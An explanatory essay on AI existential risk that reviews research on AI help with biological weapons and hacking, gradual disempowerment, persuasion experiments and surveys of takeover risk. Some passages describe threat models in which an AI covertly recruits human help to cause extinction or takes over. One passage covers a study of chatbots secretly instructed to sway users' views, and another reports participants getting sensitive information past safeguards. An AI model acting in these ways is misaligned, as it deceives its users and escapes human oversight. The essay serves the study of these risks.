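AI advice helps most with knowledge, and that limits its effect. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge unaided and a 10% chance of completing the other steps, so its overall chance of success is 5%. An AI that supplied all the knowledge would raise that chance to 10%, but couldn't raise it further unless it also helped with the other steps.

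The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard those steps can be. It had money, trained scientists and a strong wish to kill, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The failed biological attacks are good evidence for physical bottlenecks, but the cult also lacked a patient expert who could point out its mistakes, and AI might eventually fill that role.

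### Trials with novices

AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology problems that can be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological experience difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI users also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, and about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

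The advantage almost disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 who could use AI with some safety filters off completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

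So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped a little, but almost certainly didn't turn beginners into competent virologists.

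Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was partly to blame for the participants' failures. Many people had attributed these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience. Working with RAND for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, they re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices at one planning stage, and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory. But only 29 had followed a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate for hands-on work may have been as high as 41%.

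According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and a new trial might well find a larger effect. That prediction has not been tested by repeating the trial with current models, and a beginner could still find correct advice hard to carry out.

Other researchers doubt that inexperience ever offered much protection. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous practical work alone, but it is weak evidence about biological weapons, because work with living material can fail in many more ways.

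Even if AI greatly improved people's laboratory skills, the danger might increase by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold effect on those skills. This would make sense if most would-be attackers also fail at other steps.

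### Trained scientists and the companies' own ratings

Experts may be a more urgent concern than novices. In one of Anthropic's trials, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though evaluators judged none of the plans fully viable. Experts also need less help with the physical work.

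In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked this use although no law required it to. The research could also have had legitimate purposes, so the cases don't prove that anyone was planning an attack. Anthropic was able to notice the research because it hosts Claude, and would not have seen it if the scientists had used a downloaded model.

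The companies' biological risk ratings are partly precautionary. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after trials in which the model helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, but said it had not established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. These ratings justify caution, but they are weak evidence that a beginner with a chatbot could cause a pandemic.

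### Whether an engineered disease could end humanity

The RAND team that considered extinction by nuclear war unlikely was less confident about disease. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team concluded that engineered pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal and that a pandemic was a plausible, though immensely difficult, route to extinction.

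The main difficulty in wiping out humanity with a disease is that some people would isolate themselves. If a disease infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million, counting people on remote islands that had stopped letting anyone land.

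Vermeer's team studied attacks by AI itself rather than by small groups using it. The team found that to cause extinction, an AI would need to intend it, control the necessary physical systems, get human help without being found out, and keep going after society had collapsed. A terrorist group would find the last requirement especially hard, because its members could catch any disease they released and would have to hunt down isolated survivors without working transport, fuel or communications.

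Very few groups would want to cause human extinction. Most terrorists have political or religious aims that require some people to survive, and thousands of trained virologists have had dangerous skills for decades without starting a pandemic. But a group could cause a global catastrophe without wanting extinction, because a contagious disease would spread beyond its intended targets.

Extinction isn't the only existential outcome, and the RAND study deliberately left out societal collapse. According to an analysis cited by Grey and Segerie, collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable. Ord was more worried, and in *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about one in thirty, thirty times his figure for nuclear war. His estimate covers accidents and state weapons programmes as well as terrorism, so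 the risk AI adds through small groups must be smaller. The evidence for a serious risk of global catastrophe is much stronger than the evidence for a serious risk of extinction.

### AI that breaks into networks

Physical bottlenecks offer little protection against hacking, because an AI agent can carry out the whole attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many cyber defence best practices. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the costs and times of the runs.

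| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

No model had beaten AISI's small, weakly defended network until April. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat Zero Energy. The results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical".

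The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on harder targets, using real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the hardest tier. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, considers it highly likely that the spread of AI tools will give more states and private groups the ability to break into systems, and this forecast doesn't depend on AI breaking into the hardest targets.

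### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders have the same tools, and in software they have an important advantage because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how organizations can use AI to strengthen their systems, detect intruders and respond to attacks automatically. But *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that attackers can exploit AI-discovered flaws faster and on a larger scale than before.

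Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software flaws, according to New Zealand's NCSC, and Anthropic says the model can turn a previously unknown flaw into a working attack. Whether these discoveries help defenders more than attackers depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly everyone else installs the fix. A hospital that installs fixes months late gains little from defenders having found the flaw first. Britain's NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

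Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but even a vaccine designed in hours has to be tested, manufactured and distributed while people are falling ill.

### Whether a cyberattack could be existential

A cyberattack alone is very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. Even if hackers destroyed every bank's data and shut down power grids for months, killing a great many people, the survivors would still have their skills, books and most of their machines. They could rebuild, perhaps with simpler systems.

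Hacking is more dangerous when it leads to other harms. Hackers could give a nuclear power a false warning of attack, or cripple hospitals and vaccine factories during a pandemic. They could also steal the weights of a dangerous model that a company had decided to keep private. They could then run the model without its safeguards or publish the weights, and the developer could not recall them. AI models that are better at hacking make such a theft easier.

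## How societies could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over markets, culture and the state simply because these no longer depended on human participation. This loss might be easier to miss than a war, a pandemic or a sudden takeover by misaligned AI, because it could happen in peacetime, in a growing economy, with AI systems that do what their users ask.

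### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have simply by working and spending money may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always existed. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century. Companies therefore have to take ordinary people's wishes seriously, even if their owners care only about profit.

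Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A cult that ruins its members tends to run out of them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems wrote and passed on most ideas, a destructive ideology could outlast the communities it harmed. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could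 bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test. Culture shapes what people want, so it is difficult to say when it has stopped serving them.

These institutions can restrain or corrupt one another. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. A company that replaces its workers with AI has a similar motive to lobby against laws protecting jobs, and the savings give it more money to lobby with.

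### From lower wages to weaker voters

A hypothetical example illustrates the link between jobs and politics. Suppose AI triples a country's output while total wages halve. For simplicity, households own no shares. The government taxes wages and profits at 30%. It used to pay households a fifth of its revenue, and now it pays them two thirds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
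| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 12 | 81 |
| Government payments to households | 6 | 60 |
| Household income after tax | 48 | 81 |

Households are almost 70% better off and may be delighted. But wages now supply only 10% of tax revenue, down from 60%, so a workers' strike, which would soon have left the government short of money before the change, would now barely affect its revenue. Households also get about three quarters of their income from the government, up from an eighth, so the government could hurt them far more than they could hurt it.

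Citizens could still vote, however little tax they paid. But in the old economy, a government that ignored an election result would have faced strikes and tax refusals that it couldn't withstand. In the new one, it could wait for the protesters to give up, provided that its security forces stayed loyal.

States can tax AI companies and share the money, as the government in this example does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protects people's incomes by making people depend on the state's goodwill, just as the state is coming to need them less.

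Countries that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test. Many are undemocratic. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the case when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to the situation in the table. Norway, by contrast, was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Strong institutions can evidently survive large oil revenues, but Norwegians also kept working and paying tax, so their government still depended on them.

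Pensioners are another difficult case for the theory, because they do little paid work yet have great political influence in most democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from institutions that still depend on other people's work. There is no known example of a democracy in which nearly all adults did as little paid work as pensioners do.

Some proposals try to preserve people's leverage as well as their income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax AI before they lose their incentive to do so. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services than rely on cash payments. Care workers would have some leverage because people would miss them if they went on strike. But their wages would still come from AI profits, so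 the state would not depend on these workers for money.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with AI's threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). She is working with state governments instead.

### Gradual causes and sudden collapse

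*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

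If a society suffers five severe shocks in a century and each has a 1% chance of destroying it, it has about a 95% chance of surviving the century. If weaker institutions raise the risk to 5% per shock, its chance of survival falls to 77%, even though the shocks are no worse.

The smaller disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, which people usually treat as social or ethical problems. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of AI. Kasirzadeh argues that the present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. If so, someone could take existential risk seriously without believing in superintelligence.

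Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending. It needs no triggering event, and the economy may thrive throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society with failing institutions might also struggle to build chip factories and power stations. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why survivors could never rebuild, a claim that is as doubtful here as it is for nuclear war.

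### Rule without soldiers or officials

Power could also end up with a few people rather than with AI systems. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that soldiers and police limit a government even when they obey it, because they may mutiny if it treats the people they come from too badly. AI could remove this limit. An AI-run security service could watch far more people than any secret police force and break up protests before they grew. AI officials, if the government could control them, would not take bribes or build power bases of their own.

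Progress on alignment would make such a takeover easier, because the ruling group would need AI that reliably follows its orders. The group would also need machines that can patrol streets, guard prisons and repair power lines. Today's AI can't do most of that work, so any ruler still needs many people to cooperate.

For now, AI companies can sometimes refuse a government's demands, much as a military officer can refuse an order. Anthropic did something like this in its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance. But a company powerful enough to refuse a government might also be powerful enough for its unelected executives to rule in the government's place.

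A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even if its AI worked perfectly. But dictators die, and their heirs often quarrel. AI might hold a regime together through a succession, or the heirs might each have AI systems that obey them and use those systems to fight one another.

### How well AI persuades

A ruler or company that could persuade people of anything would rarely need force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. In the first, participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text message and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and were paid to prepare for about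 eight hours.

The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

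However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in such experiments also have to talk about politics, because the researchers pay them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people don't have to. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

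Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income, these effects would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points. The subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

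The two studies are compatible, because AI is very persuasive when people argue with it, but they rarely do. A company that secretly rewrote its chatbot's instructions would probably change few minds about one policy, though a shift of 1 point could still decide a close election. Outsiders could detect the rewrite by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

Neither experiment tests the larger claim about what happens to culture over decades if AI produces most of what people read and watch. But the experiments suggest who would gain influence if AI persuasion became common. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

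### What the job figures show

The best-known recent evidence on jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (2026), a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown's summary of the report, *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

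The report is weak evidence about AI, as it partly concedes. Interest rates rose over the same period, and companies ended their heavy pandemic hiring. The figures for junior staff point more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. But those industries include software and other businesses that hired unusually heavily in 2021, which would raise the average.

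RAISE US also has ties to the AI industry through partners that include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias a report, since AI companies like to seem powerful but don't like to be blamed for unemployment.

The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar work shrank. This figure matters more for gradual disempowerment because it shows that Americans as a group still earn wages and pay tax on them. The consultancy McKinsey expects this to continue. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that the country could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation.

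Past automation didn't end self-government. Industrial machines destroyed many crafts, but they made factory workers valuable, and the right to vote spread in many industrial countries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. Grey and Segerie add that if companies can multiply AI workers faster than they can build factories and infrastructure, competition could push human wages below what people need to live on.

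That reply depends on the assumption that people will have nothing left to sell. They could still do physical work until robots improve, and some customers will always prefer a human nurse or teacher. But the good job figures of the past few years don't settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues show a simple model in which wages rise early in automation, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. In that case, job figures would look reassuring until quite late.

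### When every agent obeys its own user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests the common assumption that society will be fine if each AI system serves its user well. It used five frontier models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several users wanted a share of a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Sometimes one AI agent acted for all the users, and sometimes each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

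Separate agents generally did worse. This table gives some of the results.

| Task and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 (share of the best possible result) | 64% | 30% |
| Urgent clinic bookings, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Urgent clinic bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |

The clinic figures measure how often an agent both found an urgent patient a timely appointment and rebooked the patient who was displaced, in scenarios where the medical facts arrived over several calls. Agents working for different users often failed to act at all, particularly in large groups. When four users shared a computing budget, 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted, but only 25% did when sixteen users shared one. Agents arranging a group meal or trip often finalized it before reading a message containing someone's special request.

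The groups mostly wasted resources, and the results don't show people losing power. Paliskara and colleagues also did not test whether human assistants would have done better. Simple instructions solved some of the problems. Clinic agents with clearer booking rules succeeded 95% of the time, more often than the single agent. Still, the experiments show that AI that tries to help each person doesn't automatically produce a good outcome for society. Putting one agent in charge of everything often worked better, but if societies did this on a large scale, whoever controlled the central system would gain enormous power.

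Similar agents can also make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because the people increasingly took the less-crowded road. Anyone who had let an agent choose for them would have lost about half an hour on average.

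### Why competition matters even if AI obeys

Obedient AI can leave everyone worse off if each company keeps the gains from automating but shares the losses with the others. Imagine ten companies that can each gain 5 by replacing their staff with AI. Each replacement costs all ten companies 1, because people without wages buy less. Automating therefore leaves a company 4 better off than not automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each gains 5 and loses 10, for a net loss of 5.

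No AI system in this example disobeys anyone, and no company wants the result. A company that kept its staff on principle would be the worst off, losing 9 and gaining nothing. The numbers could easily be different, and in a richer economy the gains might outweigh the losses. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to replace human decisions as human work, because a firm that waits for a manager's approval will lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds.

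Governments face this pressure too. A country that insists on human judgement in its army and civil service may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

### Why the loss might be permanent

The claim that people could never regain their influence is the weakest part of the argument. People have regained it after centuries of slavery, serfdom and absolute monarchy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that all those systems still needed people. A regime that starved its peasants or drove its soldiers to mutiny weakened itself and could fall, but a state run on AI might treat people just as badly without becoming weaker.

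Competition between states might not help either, even though it has destroyed many bad governments. It rewards strong states, and in this scenario a state no longer needs healthy, educated and willing citizens to be strong.

People might also lose the skills they would need to take over again. If students expect AI to do a job, fewer of them will train for it. After a generation, nobody may know how to run the power grid without AI, and switching off the AI would then shut down the grid too.

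All this makes recovery difficult, but the loss counts as permanent only if recovery is close to impossible. If people have a 10% chance of regaining control in any decade, they have about a 65% chance of doing so within a century and more than a 99% chance within five centuries. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every decade, because skills fade and the state gains more control, the chance that they ever recover is only about 19%. The argument for permanence therefore depends on whether people's chances keep shrinking, and nobody has good evidence about that.

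Obedient AI is also a reason for hope, because ordinary people whose AI systems serve them faithfully can ask those systems how to organize, expose abuses and win back influence. This would help less if governments and large companies had far more computing power, or if the systems' providers belonged to the group people wanted to remove from power. Permanent loss of control seems most plausible if AI weakens people's bargaining power and a small group also controls the most capable systems.

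Even a permanent loss of control might not be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich and comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction, and if permanent it would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources to its own ends. Others might accept a safe and pleasant life with little influence, which is roughly what most people in history would have asked for. But that life would depend entirely on someone else's goodwill and could end at any time, so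 relative disempowerment could become absolute.

### Which rules would make a difference

Safety tests for frontier models would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a model could pass every test and still replace the workers and officials on whom people's influence depends. Most of the relevant rules belong to other areas of law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenues to support people and keep them involved in important industries. They also want governments to measure AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so people notice the change while they can still respond.

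Limits on AI in the police and the army would address the concentration of power more directly. A law could require human officers to carry out every arrest and every order to fire on a crowd, and give them the right to refuse. This would give citizens some of the protection that the reluctant soldiers of 1991 gave Russians, as long as the government obeyed the law.

Some useful rules would apply to the platforms where agents interact. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with a check that stopped an agent from finalizing anything until it had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the check. Shops and booking sites could introduce such checks without changing any model.

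Rules that keep people involved usually cost something, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look harder for ways around them as the cost rises. Countries face the same temptation. If only some protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those where people matter least. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

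## How far the warnings and probability estimates can be trusted

People who argue about these pathways often give the outcome a single probability, known as "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Surveys reduce the influence of such extremes, but their results depend heavily on who answers and exactly what the question describes.

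### What the main surveys asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now three years old. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those contacted. Roughly half estimated the likelihood that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the others saw slightly different wordings of the question.

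| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Same | 655 others | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Same | 661 others | The same, because humans can't control AI, no date | 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
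| Same | 88 superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |

The 10% in the third row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that describing a cause makes a disaster seem more likely. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked about AI's existential risk.

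Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers varied much less and had a median of 10%. These answers add little evidence, because the models' training data probably included the human surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters.

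The 2022 tournament in the table brought experts together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and encouraged them to persuade one another. The two groups' final estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by about a factor of eight. Unlike Grace's question, the tournament's definition excluded futures in which people survive under permanent AI control.

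In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups had underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts, who were the more worried group, came closer on that question, but across all subjects, including climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

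The institute's newer panel suggests that expectations about speed explain part of the disagreement. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists both said that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, which is essentially premise 3. So anyone who gave a low number in 2022 because they expected slow progress has a reason to raise it.

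AI experts in the 2022 tournament, though a different group, gave a catastrophe of the same size a 12% chance by 2100 without any assumption about speed. So even the 10% isn't clearly a sign of growing alarm.

### Forecasts with and without precautions

None of these surveys asked about existential risk both with and without binding rules, although the claim about unregulated AI depends on that difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers over three rounds.

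The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue existing practices and add no precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the 24 risks.

| Source of harm | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
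|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

On these figures, reasonable precautions would reduce each risk by roughly 40% to 60%. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or \$100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The second future could also consist mostly of voluntary measures, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined it differently. The study is therefore good evidence that experts think precautions work, but weaker evidence of their confidence in laws.

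Two higher estimates do assume that nothing holds AI back. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion of existential risk, which asked Grace's question but specified "unimpeded" progress. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains more of the difference from Grace's result than the added word does.

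*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neither source gives a matching figure with those measures in place, so we can't tell from them how much the measures would reduce the risk.

### Paul Christiano's warning

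The most prominent recent warning from an individual came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, later led AI safety work for the US government, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

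A week later, he said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems run the world and people have no more power to stop them than an ordinary person has to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he didn't give a figure for extinction. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI accidents reduced every other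 cause of death in proportion, they would overtake cancer at 20% of all deaths. Taken literally, his remark therefore implies that most people in the room had roughly a 20% or greater chance of dying in an AI accident.

Christiano was alarmed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The researchers in Grace's survey had given AI only an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years. Christiano therefore has good reason to think that many experts underestimated the speed of progress. But a takeover also requires AI systems to seek power and to defeat the people resisting them, and mathematical results provide little evidence about either.

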